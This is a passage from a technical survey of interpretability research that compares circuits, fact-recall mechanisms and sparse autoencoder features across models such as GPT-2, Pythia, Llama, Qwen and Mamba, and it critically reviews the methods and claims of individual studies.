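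High accuracy would not show that another model uses GPT-2 small's algorithm, because a different algorithm can give the same answers. For example, a model could raise the scores of all names in the prompt and then lower each score according to how often that name has occurred. It would choose "Mary" without excluding "John" as a separate step.

### How much circuits vary within one model

These comparisons are easiest to interpret if each model has one circuit for the task, or if searches of the same model at least return similar circuits. Two 2026 papers give reasons to doubt this.

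Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the prompts of the name task. Some versions had three people or an extra sentence. Others reversed the order of the names, replaced them with "Person X" and "Person Y", or used the passive ("John was given a drink by"), so that the missing name was the giver's. For each version, Rai and colleagues found a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges. They then tested each circuit on another version and compared its faithfulness with that of the circuit found for that version, allowing for sampling noise.

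Each version's circuit worked on the other version in only three of the 21 pairs compared this way, seven each in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In 14 pairs only one circuit worked on the other version, and in four neither did. None of the three pairs that transferred both ways was in GPT-2 small. Some of GPT-2 small's failures may reflect the model's weakness, since it chose the right name in only 61% of the three-person prompts. But Llama answered every version perfectly and still had two pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other version.

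A single faithful circuit can also hide such differences. Rai and colleagues ran a circuit search on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object was in which box. In Llama, the circuits found separately for the two tasks did not work on each other's prompts, with faithfulness of 0.12 and −0.17. The search on the mixture returned one circuit with faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Almost all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits, so a researcher who saw only the combined circuit could easily mistake it for one mechanism.

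Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead repeated the search in GPT-2 small on the same task. They looked for circuits that work when every other edge is set to zero, and penalised each new search for choosing edges that an earlier circuit had used. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both ranked the correct name above the repeated one on every prompt. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, roughly half as many.

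The circuits varied widely even without the penalty. Across 20 searches from different random starting points, only 20 edges, 0.3% of all those found, appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated searches do not converge on a common core, and that a discovered circuit is one of many valid explanations.

The first conclusion seems too strong. If each search had chosen about 3% of the edges at random, the 20 circuits would almost certainly have had no edges in common. Chen and colleagues also found that intersections of their circuits still exceeded 90% accuracy when reduced to 11 edges, and that three edges alone achieved 86.7%. These results look like evidence of a small core, but when Chen and colleagues split the prompts by the order of the names, they also found separate circuits that avoided all three edges.

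The three edges lead from the input through the first MLP and head 7 of layer 10 to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a *negative* name mover. A plausible explanation is that, with no input to its queries and keys, the head attends equally to every token and lowers a name's score each time the name occurs. "John" occurs twice, so its score falls further than that of "Mary". If that is right, these edges pass the test without raising the score of "Mary", because passing requires only that "Mary" score higher than "John".

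Some of the apparent variety among the circuits also comes from how little researchers require them to reproduce. Using Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when the search optimised for the task answer. The figure rose to 34% when the search optimised for matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike the backup heads, which matter after damage. Their experiments show only that each circuit is sufficient on its own, with about 96% of the edges set to zero, which is far from normal operation. The results for the two circuits that share 96 edges are also puzzling. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though all but those 96 edges of the second circuit remained.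 Either the shared edges are disproportionately important, or other edges interfere with the second circuit.

### Why low overlap between models proves little

If the name circuits of two models share 10% of their edges, but circuits from two searches of the same model also share only 10%, the comparison provides no evidence that the models use different mechanisms. The table shows how much circuits can differ within one model. Overlap here means the number of edges common to all the circuits divided by the number that appear in any of them.

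| What changed between searches | Models and task | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for reusing edges | GPT-2 small, names | 4.1% for one pair |
| Random starting point, optimising for the answer | GPT-2 small, names | 6.4% for the least similar pair |
| Order in which the search tested heads | GPT-2 small, names | 29% across all runs |
| Random starting point, optimising for the full output | GPT-2 small, names | 34% for the least similar pair |
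| Version of the prompt | Three models, four tasks | Medians of 45% to 55% |

The first four rows come from Chen and colleagues and the last from Rai and colleagues. The figures are not directly comparable because the search methods and the summaries of overlap differ. This is a reason for researchers to measure the variation with their own method before comparing models. They should hold the prompts and the performance measure fixed, run the search several times on each model, and check whether circuits from different models differ more than circuits from the same model.

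Edge overlap between models is often not well defined, because models such as GPT-2 small and Llama have different numbers of layers and heads. To measure it, a researcher must first decide which components correspond, and a poor choice will lower the overlap further.

High overlap is also not a reliable sign of a shared mechanism. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, median overlap was 54% for pairs of prompt versions whose circuits transferred both ways, 55% for pairs with transfer in only one direction, and 45% for pairs with no transfer. Overlap could therefore help identify pairs with no transfer, but it could not distinguish two-way transfer from one-way transfer.

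This problem is less of a concern for the Pythia results because Tigges and colleagues compared the roles of heads, which can match even when the edges do not. But they looked for roles already known from GPT-2 small. Finding these roles shows that Pythia has a circuit of this kind, but it may also have others that do the same task.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a mapping from the components of a small model to those of a larger one, instead of matching them by hand. They then tested whether the small model's circuit could predict a faithful circuit in the larger model.

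The method starts with a list *s* of importance scores for the small model's heads and MLPs. A learned matrix *W* converts these into predicted scores for the larger model, *sW*, and a further function turns each prediction into a number *m* between 0 and 1. Shao and colleagues then run the larger model on a corrupted prompt and set each component's activation to

*m* · (clean activation) + (1 − *m*) · (corrupted activation)

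Training adjusts *W* so that the larger model's output matches its output on the clean prompt, with a penalty on the average *m* to keep the circuit small. The method doesn't require an existing circuit for the larger model, but it does require running that model many times.

The test score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and a random mapping scores 0.25. On the name task, the circuit predicted for a 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 model from a 1-billion-parameter one scored 0.35 after training on the same task and 0.31 after training only on five other tasks. A circuit found directly in the larger model scored 0.28.

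The 0.31 is the better evidence of transfer, because when *W* is trained on the name task itself, it may simply learn which components matter in the larger model, regardless of the small model's scores. But 0.31 is still a modest result. The direct search it beat was barely better than a random mapping, and shuffling the small model's scores still gave 0.28. The subtraction result is more convincing. After *W* was trained on other tasks, the predicted circuit scored 0.49, compared with 0.25 when the small model's scores were shuffled.

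Shao and colleagues also tried a fixed mapping that matched layers by relative depth. It scored 0.25 on all six tasks, no better than the random mapping. Even within Llama-3, a component's relative depth in the small model was not enough to find its counterpart in the larger one.

Transfer weakened when the size gap grew. On multiple-choice questions, the best predicted circuit for the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.48, about the same as the 0.47 for the circuit found by direct search. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the circuit predicted from the same small model scored 0.51, while the one found by direct search scored 1.02. Prediction did even worse in Qwen2.5 when going from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, scoring 0.30 against 1.07 for direct search. Each pair of models came from the same family, so the study did not test whether a circuit from Llama can predict one in Qwen.

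## Where models store facts: GPT-2 XL, Llama, Qwen and Mamba

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to supply the answer from its weights, whereas in the name-choosing task the answer appears in the prompt. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, does this. It concluded that the model's MLPs retrieve the fact at the last token of the subject's name, which is "Needle" if each word is one token. Other researchers have since found much the same pattern in several families, but they disagree about how far Qwen follows it.

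### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that compares three runs of a model on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher records its activations and the probability of the correct answer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial lists of numbers for the subject's tokens. The model can no longer recognise the Space Needle, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
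3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but the researcher copies one activation back from the clean run. If the probability recovers, that activation carries information the model needs for the answer.

The indirect effect of an activation is *P*_restored − *P*_corrupted, where each *P* is the probability of the correct answer in that run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered this probability in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the whole activation at layer 15 of the last subject token recovered 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues also restored the MLP outputs and the attention outputs separately, several neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention was more important at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

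In a second test, called severing, Meng and colleagues checked whether a restored activation's effect depends on the MLPs after it. They restored an activation at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Severing attention produced no such change. They inferred that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

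These are averages, and some facts don't fit them. For example, when GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

Meng and colleagues also traced two smaller GPT-2 models and two EleutherAI models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). The MLPs had large effects at the last subject token in all four, but the effect peaked at different layers. Early attention was more prominent in the EleutherAI models than in GPT-2. The researchers suggested that those models might have to process the subject's name within a layer or two because they have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL.

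### Tracing does not show where to edit

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing facts. Their method, ROME, makes a small change to one MLP's weights so that, for example, the representation of the Space Needle leads to "Paris". The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the model stored facts in its MLPs.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that an edit can succeed regardless of where tracing places the fact. They compared tracing results with ROME's editing success on 652 facts in GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. There was little variation to explain outside the last layer, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible improvement in every other layer tested. But because edits worked in all of those layers, a successful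 edit is weak evidence that the edited layer originally held the fact.

### Seventeen models and three tests

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the restoring and severing tests on 17 models: five GPT, three Llama, five Qwen2.5, and four Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further to reason at length. They tested each model on 100 facts that it completed correctly.

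They added a knockout test, which sets the output of either attention or the MLPs to zero at the last subject token, in five consecutive layers at a time. They then measured what share of the model's 50 highest-scoring tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. If a knockout lowers this share, the model has lost some of its information about the subject.

The table shows the results for the four models that Choe and colleagues discuss in the most detail. For the severing test, it shows how much the indirect effect fell when they severed the layer where that effect was most concentrated.

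| Model | Restoring points to | Fall after severing attention | Fall after severing MLP | Knockout points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Early MLPs | 31% | 70% | Early MLPs |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Early MLPs | 11% | 89% | Early MLPs |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Early attention | 8% | 84% | Early attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Early attention | 0% | 84% | Early attention |

Choe and colleagues conclude that GPT and Llama follow the original pattern of recalling facts through early MLPs, while Qwen models rely more on early attention. The DeepSeek models mostly resembled their base models, so the one based on Llama also relied on early MLPs.

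The families differed more than this summary reflects. Restoring early attention had a notable effect in GPT-2 Large. In Llama-3.2-3B, restoration showed no clear role for early attention, but knocking it out did considerable damage. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Across the Qwen family, restoration pointed to both attention and MLPs in the early layers.

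### Why restoring and severing disagreed

In the two Qwen-based models in the table, restoring early attention recovered much of the lost probability, but severing it made almost no difference. Choe and colleagues think severing didn't properly suppress attention, because information can reach the same place by other routes. They trust the knockout test more because it removes attention's output altogether.

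Both results could also be correct. Early attention at "Needle" may collect "Space" from the preceding token, and the MLPs may then retrieve facts about the Space Needle. Restoring attention's output would help because it gives the MLPs the full name. The severing test, however, starts from a restored activation that may already contain the full name. Freezing attention after that point would do little, while freezing the MLPs would still prevent retrieval. On this account, Qwen's MLPs retrieve facts just as GPT-2's do, but they depend on early attention for their input.

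*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to the ROME work, reports the same combination of results in GPT-J. Restoring attention in the earliest layers had a strong effect, but the severing test suggested that attention was not an important part of the recall itself. The paper suggests that the early effect probably came from GPT-J recognising the subject's several tokens as one name.

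The knockout test can't distinguish between these explanations. If the MLPs need a name that attention supplies, removing attention will make the model lose facts about the subject, even if the attention weights store none of them. The test also measures how many subject-related words the model ranks highly, not whether it can complete a particular fact.

Choe and colleagues repeated the restoring test on 100 sentences whose subjects were single tokens, so there was no name to assemble. Early attention still had a stronger effect in the two small Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL or Llama-3.2-1B, so name assembly can't be the whole explanation. But a head can also attend to the current token, so early attention might still be preparing the subject for the MLPs rather than retrieving facts about it. Researchers could check whether the early attention output already contains the answer ("Seattle")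 or only the identity of the subject.

### Newer results for Llama and Qwen

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as a baseline for models of a different type. Using several hundred facts per model, they measured the indirect effect as a share of the probability lost to the noise, which makes models easier to compare. The effect came mainly from the early MLPs in both models, with a smaller contribution from early attention in Qwen.

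The two studies therefore agree that early attention matters more in Qwen than in Llama, but disagree about whether it matters more than the MLPs. Since Choe and colleagues also found MLP effects across the Qwen family, the difference is probably one of degree. The role of early attention may not be unique to Qwen. *Too Late to Recall* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports that early MLPs and early attention mattered at the subject's tokens in every language model tested.

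Choe and colleagues recommend that editing methods for Qwen target attention more than MLPs. So far this seems unnecessary. Park and Jo edited 500 facts in the MLPs of each model, and the edit succeeded for all 500 in Qwen and 494 in Llama. The same method worked in both families, but they had to choose the layers separately, because the best results came from layers 1 to 4 in Llama and 7 to 10 in Qwen. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, the successful edits in Qwen are not evidence that its facts are in the MLPs.

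Other evidence suggests that a fact may not be stored in a single location. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looked for the smallest sets of layers that could turn a subject into an answer. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

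They first copied the subject's activation at one layer into all later layers, to find how early the model could stop processing the subject. On average, this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. They then tried to bypass earlier layers by giving them activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers. Most facts depended on several layers, though not always consecutive ones. They could bypass at least one layer for 33% of facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen.

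For more than 80% of the facts in each model, Hochman and colleagues also found a different set of layers that produced the right answer, usually deeper in the model. They suggest this could explain why edits can succeed outside the places that tracing identifies. An edit may only need to change one necessary step, which need not be where the model stores the fact.

This study treats each layer as a unit, so it can't show whether attention or the MLPs are responsible. Hochman and colleagues also don't know whether the models normally use the deeper routes, or only when an intervention blocks the usual ones. Even so, both models had redundant routes, which is a reason to be cautious about any test that removes one component and measures its importance by the resulting drop in performance.

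### Mamba and models that read in both directions

Mamba has no attention heads or MLPs, so it cannot store facts in the same components as GPT-2 XL. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tested whether it still recalls them at the same point in the text. They compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with a Pythia model of the same size.

They corrupted the prompt by changing its subject rather than by adding noise. For instance, they replaced Michael Jordan with Pelé, so that the answer changed from basketball to soccer. They then restored activations from the original prompt. Across 400 facts, restoring Mamba's activations had strong effects at the last subject token in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Meng and colleagues had found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL.

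The part of Mamba that carries information forward from earlier tokens mattered mainly at the end of the prompt, much as attention does in a transformer. But Sharma and colleagues found no part of Mamba that behaved like Pythia's MLPs, which had effects at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. Mamba's most important weights, those that produce each block's final output, mattered at both the subject and the end of the prompt.

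ROME also worked on Mamba. Sharma and colleagues could insert facts by changing any of three weight matrices over a range of early and middle layers, and changing the output weights worked best. Another method, which uses a linear function to approximate how a model gets from a subject to an answer, had similar success in Mamba and Pythia, reproducing more than half the answers for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

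One common method transferred only partly to Mamba. In a transformer, researchers can stop one token from attending to another and see how that affects the model. Mamba mixes information from earlier tokens in a way that makes it difficult to block a single connection, so Sharma and colleagues could only block a token's information from reaching *all* later tokens. The results were consistent with the transformer pattern, but the researchers couldn't isolate the role of the last token.

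Sharma and colleagues speculate that the shared pattern arises because these models process text from left to right. Such a model can first identify the whole subject at the end of its name, so that would be a natural place to retrieve facts about it. If they are right, any model that predicts text in this order should show a similar pattern.

Masked diffusion models are a useful test of this idea because they can use words after the subject while processing it. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Park and Jo traced two of these models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and again found the main early site in the MLPs at the last subject token. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the pattern, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch.

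The pattern therefore doesn't require reading from left to right, though doing so may strengthen it. When Park and Jo compared facts that the models answered with similar confidence, the peak effect in LLaDA was 18% to 57% of that in Llama.

Edits at the same location also didn't always work equally well. Edits to the early MLPs worked for 92% of one-token answers in LLaDA and 99% in Llama. For two-token answers, they worked in 7 of 12 cases in LLaDA and 12 of 13 in Llama. These samples are tiny, but Park and Jo saw the same decline in a larger test with longer answers. They traced it to the way diffusion models write. The edit had prepared LLaDA to fill in a completely blank answer, but not one with some tokens already in place. Including partly filled answers when computing the edit restored much of the lost performance.

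### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

Qwen2.5's attention design differs from that of GPT-2 and Pythia, which may explain its unusual results. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), a single-author preprint, claims more broadly that this design concentrates a model's circuits in very few heads, whatever the model's size.

In standard multi-head attention, which GPT-2 and Pythia use, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, a group of *r* heads shares one set, known as a key-value head, though each head keeps its own queries. Head *i* computes

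softmax(*Q*ᵢ*K*_gᵀ / √*d*) *V*_g, with *g* = ⌊*i*/*r*⌋

where *Q*ᵢ contains the head's own queries, *K*_g and *V*_g are the keys and values of its group, and *d* is the length of a query or key. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 heads in each layer but only two key-value heads, so six heads depend on each. Developers use the design because a model has to keep fewer keys and values in memory while it generates text.

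Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. He tested them on indirect object identification, induction with random tokens, and recall of 493 facts such as the capital of France. For each task, he ablated heads in order of importance until performance fell by 80%. According to his tables, this took one to six ablations in the Qwen models and two to 135 in the Pythia models. He attributes the difference to grouped-query attention's shared key-value heads, which create bottlenecks that multi-head attention lacks. If he is right, many large models should be easier to analyse than researchers expect, because grouped-query attention is now common.

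But one ablation disables more heads in Qwen than in Pythia. Removing a key-value head disables every attention head that depends on it, which is six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, seven in Qwen2.5-7B and only one in Pythia. The table therefore shows each result as a number of ablations and, in brackets, as a share of the model's key-value heads, which in Pythia are the same as its attention heads.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
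|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 2 (0.5%) | 1 (1.8%) | 3 (0.3%) | 1 (0.9%) |
| Induction | 22 (5.7%) | 6 (10.7%) | 28 (2.7%) | 6 (5.4%) |
| Facts each model knows | 36 (9.4%) | 1 (1.8%) | 4 (0.4%) | 1 (0.9%) |
| Facts all models in the family know | 50 (13.0%) | 1 (1.8%) | 93 (9.1%) | 1 (0.9%) |

By this measure, Pythia's circuits for indirect objects and induction are more concentrated than Qwen's. Qwen's induction percentages could be too high, because they are based on the assumption that each ablation removed a different key-value head. The five most important heads that Venkatesh lists for indirect objects in Qwen2.5-1.5B all share one key-value head, so his ranking may count one intervention several times. Either way, the number of ablations alone can't show which family has more concentrated circuits.

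The difference on facts is larger, though not consistent. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only four on the full set of facts it knew. The highest figure comes from Pythia-160M, which needed ablations of 135 of its 144 heads. Its facts may depend mostly on the MLPs, which Venkatesh did not ablate, rather than being spread over those 135 heads, so his experiment gives little evidence about where either family stores facts.

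### Damage that may not be specific to the task

In the two larger Qwen models, the most important heads for both indirect objects and facts were in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer builds on that layer's output, so damaging it could impair almost anything the model does. In each of these models, the same key-value head was also the most important for both tasks, although choosing a name from the prompt has little to do with recalling the capital of France. One would expect this overlap if removing the head caused general damage.

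Venkatesh's controls don't rule out the possibility that removing the layer 0 head damages the model generally. He ablated heads and layers elsewhere in the model and found little or no harm, which shows that layer 0 is unusually important. But he reports no test of whether the model could still predict unrelated text without the layer 0 head, so we can't tell whether the head belongs to a circuit for facts or is a component the model needs for everything. General damage would also explain why the same head remained the most important for both easy and difficult facts, which Venkatesh presents as evidence that circuits in Qwen are stable.

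The baseline on indirect objects was weak too. The Pythia models' logit differences ranged from 0.29 to 0.55, while Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 in GPT-2 small on their own prompts. A difference of 0.29 makes the correct name only about a third more probable than the other, so a small disturbance could remove 80% of that difference. The induction test is doubtful for Pythia-160M, which did far worse than chance even though Olsson and colleagues had found induction heads in much smaller models.

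Several of Venkatesh's figures also conflict:

- He gives eight ablations for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B in the text but one in the table.
- He summarises the Pythia results as 4 to 135 ablations across all tasks, but the table for indirect objects shows 2 to 5.
- He attributes a 97.2% loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B to removing one key-value head in one place and all the heads in layer 0 in another.

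The first conflict matters most, because Venkatesh describes the change from eight ablations to one as a sudden transition between the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models. If the table is right, all three Qwen models needed one ablation, so this count shows no transition. Removing layer 0 did have a much smaller effect on the smallest model, reducing its accuracy by 36.4%, but three model sizes are too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

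### What would separate the design from the family

Even with better measurements, Pythia and Qwen2.5 would be a poor pair for testing attention design because, as Venkatesh acknowledges, they also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. He also prompted them differently on the factual questions, giving Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen a question-and-answer format.

Llama shares Qwen's attention design but not its training. Choe and colleagues list Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B as using grouped-query attention, and both recalled facts mainly in early MLPs. Grouped-query attention therefore can't by itself explain why early attention matters more in Qwen. Choe and colleagues also considered MLP size, the number of heads and vocabulary size, but none accounted for the pattern across models.

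The Llama results are less direct evidence about Venkatesh's claim, because Choe and colleagues did not count how many heads each model needs. He could easily test it by running the same ablations on Llama 3. If Llama's circuits were as spread out as Pythia's, the attention design would be an unlikely cause.

A decisive test would compare two models trained with the same data, tokenizer, size and random seed, one with multi-head attention and the other with grouped-query attention, and repeat this for several seeds. Researchers would give both models the same prompts and ablate equal numbers of heads, removing them from the multi-head model in groups of the same size. They would also measure how much worse each model predicts unrelated text. If Venkatesh is right, the grouped-query model should fail the task after fewer ablations while still predicting other text well. Tracing facts in the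 same pairs would show whether grouped-query attention moves recall towards early attention.

Researchers could run a version of this experiment with less compute by converting a trained model. *GQA* (2023), the paper that Venkatesh cites for the design, describes how to convert a multi-head model by averaging the keys and values within each group. Researchers could convert a Pythia model this way, then train the original and the converted version further on the same data. However, the circuits would already have formed under multi-head attention. Even if they stayed spread out after the conversion, a model trained with grouped-query attention from the start might have developed more concentrated ones.

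## Sparse autoencoder features and representations across models

Features are in some ways easier to compare across models than attention heads or MLPs, since models of any size can have a direction that represents, say, text in French. But researchers first have to find the features, and the usual tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), introduces differences of its own.

### How an SAE learns features

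To train an SAE, researchers run a language model over a large body of text, keeping its weights fixed, and collect its activations at one layer. For each activation *h*, a list of *D* numbers, the SAE computes

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d

Here *z* is a much longer list with one entry per feature, and *ĥ* is the SAE's reconstruction of *h*. Each feature has an encoder direction, a row of *W*ₑ, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, a column of *W*_d, which the feature adds to the reconstruction.

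Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² while allowing only a few features to be active at once. ReLU SAEs usually limit the number of active features by penalizing the size of the entries in *z*. TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest entries and set the rest to zero.

A sparse autoencoder's training objective doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers work out what a feature represents afterwards, either by reading the texts that activate it most strongly or by intervening along its decoder direction, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. They hope the description of the activations that minimizes this objective uses the same concepts as the model, but a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee it.

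### How researchers match features

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 12 in another. The most direct way to match features across two models is to run both models on the same text and correlate the features' activations token by token. This requires the tokens to line up, so it works best for models that split text in the same way.

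If both SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, researchers can also compare the features' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This doesn't work between models, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of them.

Suppose two SAEs, trained on models A and B, have three features each. The table gives invented correlations between their activations.

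| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (weekdays) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 (months) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A3 (French text) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If each A feature is matched with its highest-scoring B feature, A1 and A2 are both matched with B1. With a threshold of 0.7, two of the three A features then have a match. If each B feature can be used only once, the pairing with the highest total score is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, and only A1–B1 meets the threshold. The same data therefore give a match rate of 67% or 33%, depending on the rule. For thousands of features, researchers find the best one-to-one pairing with the Hungarian algorithm. The scores should also be compared with a random baseline. If A3 scored 0.25 with a scrambled version of model B, its 0.30 with B3 would be weak evidence of a match.

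After pairing features from two models, researchers can compare the geometry of the two sets. If the weekday direction is close to the month direction and far from the French direction in both models, the geometry matches, even though the directions have different coordinates.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features from both models at once, so features don't have to be matched between separate dictionaries. It takes both models' activations on the same text, computes a single list of feature activations *z*, and uses a separate decoder to reconstruct each model's activations. A feature is shared if its decoder vectors for both models are substantial in size, and specific to model A if its vector for model B is close to zero.

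### Neurons that recur across seeds

Neurons are a useful starting point because researchers can compare them without training an SAE. Gurnee and colleagues compared models trained from five random seeds by measuring each neuron's excess correlation. For each of the other four models, they took the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in that model and subtracted its highest correlation with any unit in a randomly rotated version of a layer. The excess correlation is the average of these four differences.

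The baseline rotates a layer's activations, which mixes its neurons together and so keeps the layer's information but not the individual neurons. Subtracting this baseline from the correlation between neurons gives the excess correlation, which measures how much better they match than they would if individual neurons had no special role. Neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 counted as universal. They made up 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues could not explain why GPT-2 small was so much higher. Pythia-160M is close to it in size but has a much lower share, which does not fit the possible explanation that larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons.

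They also acknowledge that no threshold is correct in principle, and the choice greatly affects the result. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, using five seeds of GPT-2 small at three points in training. Three quarters of the way through training, 5.7% of neurons counted as universal at the threshold of 0.5, 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6.

Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions considerably, while ablating all the others changed them very little. If correct, this would mean that the predictions depend mostly on the neurons the seeds share. But the others make up about 94% of the neurons, so it would be surprising if GPT-2 small could lose them all with so little effect. The result needs an independent check, preferably one that also ablates random groups of the same size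 as the universal group.

The universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined often respond to simple properties of the text. Many activate on one word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 English letters have neurons that respond to the letter and to tokens beginning with it. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical form such as the plural, or a topic. The simpler of these neurons are favourable cases for generalization for the same reason that previous-token heads are.

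Some general patterns held across more models than one-to-one matches between neurons did. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years, became more common after the middle of the model. Near the output, neurons that lower such scores became much more common. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Two models can therefore have the same kinds of neuron at similar relative depths, even if few of their neurons match one to one.

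### SAE features in related models

Models could also share features that are spread over many neurons. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They proposed that even if SAEs trained on two models learn different individual features, the features may be arranged in similar ways.

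The main comparisons were between two sizes of Pythia, two generations of Gemma, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The models in each pair came from one developer's line and used the same tokenizer, because the method paired features by their activations on the same tokens. The results therefore don't show whether Gemma and Llama, for instance, share features.

Lan and colleagues paired each feature with its most correlated partner, then filtered the pairs. They removed features that responded mainly to tokens such as punctuation and spaces, pairs whose most activating tokens shared no keyword, and cases in which several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. The share ranged from 10% to 30%, except for Llama, where it was 7%.

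They then compared the geometry of the remaining decoder directions with two measures that ignore rotation. SVCCA finds combinations of coordinates that correlate strongly across the two sets, and RSA measures whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. The highest scores were generally between middle layers. For layer 11 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and layer 21 of the 9-billion-parameter version, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same features at random. RSA was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 at random, so the distances between features agreed much less closely than the SVCCA score alone would suggest.

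Some groups of features for related concepts also matched. In Pythia, 24 pairs of features about emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. But the 21 pairs about countries in the two generations of Gemma scored 0.39, which was not significantly higher than the score for shuffled pairs.

These baselines are good evidence that the retained pairs correspond to each other. But Lan and colleagues filtered out most of the features, and the baselines provide little evidence about those. The filter also favours agreement, since it keeps only pairs that respond to some of the same words.

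Summary statistics make it easier to compare models from different families because they don't require matching tokens or features. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, compares SAEs for GPT-2 small and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the same 688 texts, which included the same ideas expressed in different forms, such as symbols and prose. In both models, the features most specific to a category of text mainly followed the form, while the full pattern of active features grouped texts by topic. The ranking of text categories by how many features they activated was also similar (*ρ* = 0.87). However, topic grouping appeared at every GPT-2 layer tested but only at the last layer of Gemma. The similarities are in how the features behave as a group, and they could arise even if the two models shared few individual features.

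### When two SAEs of one model disagree

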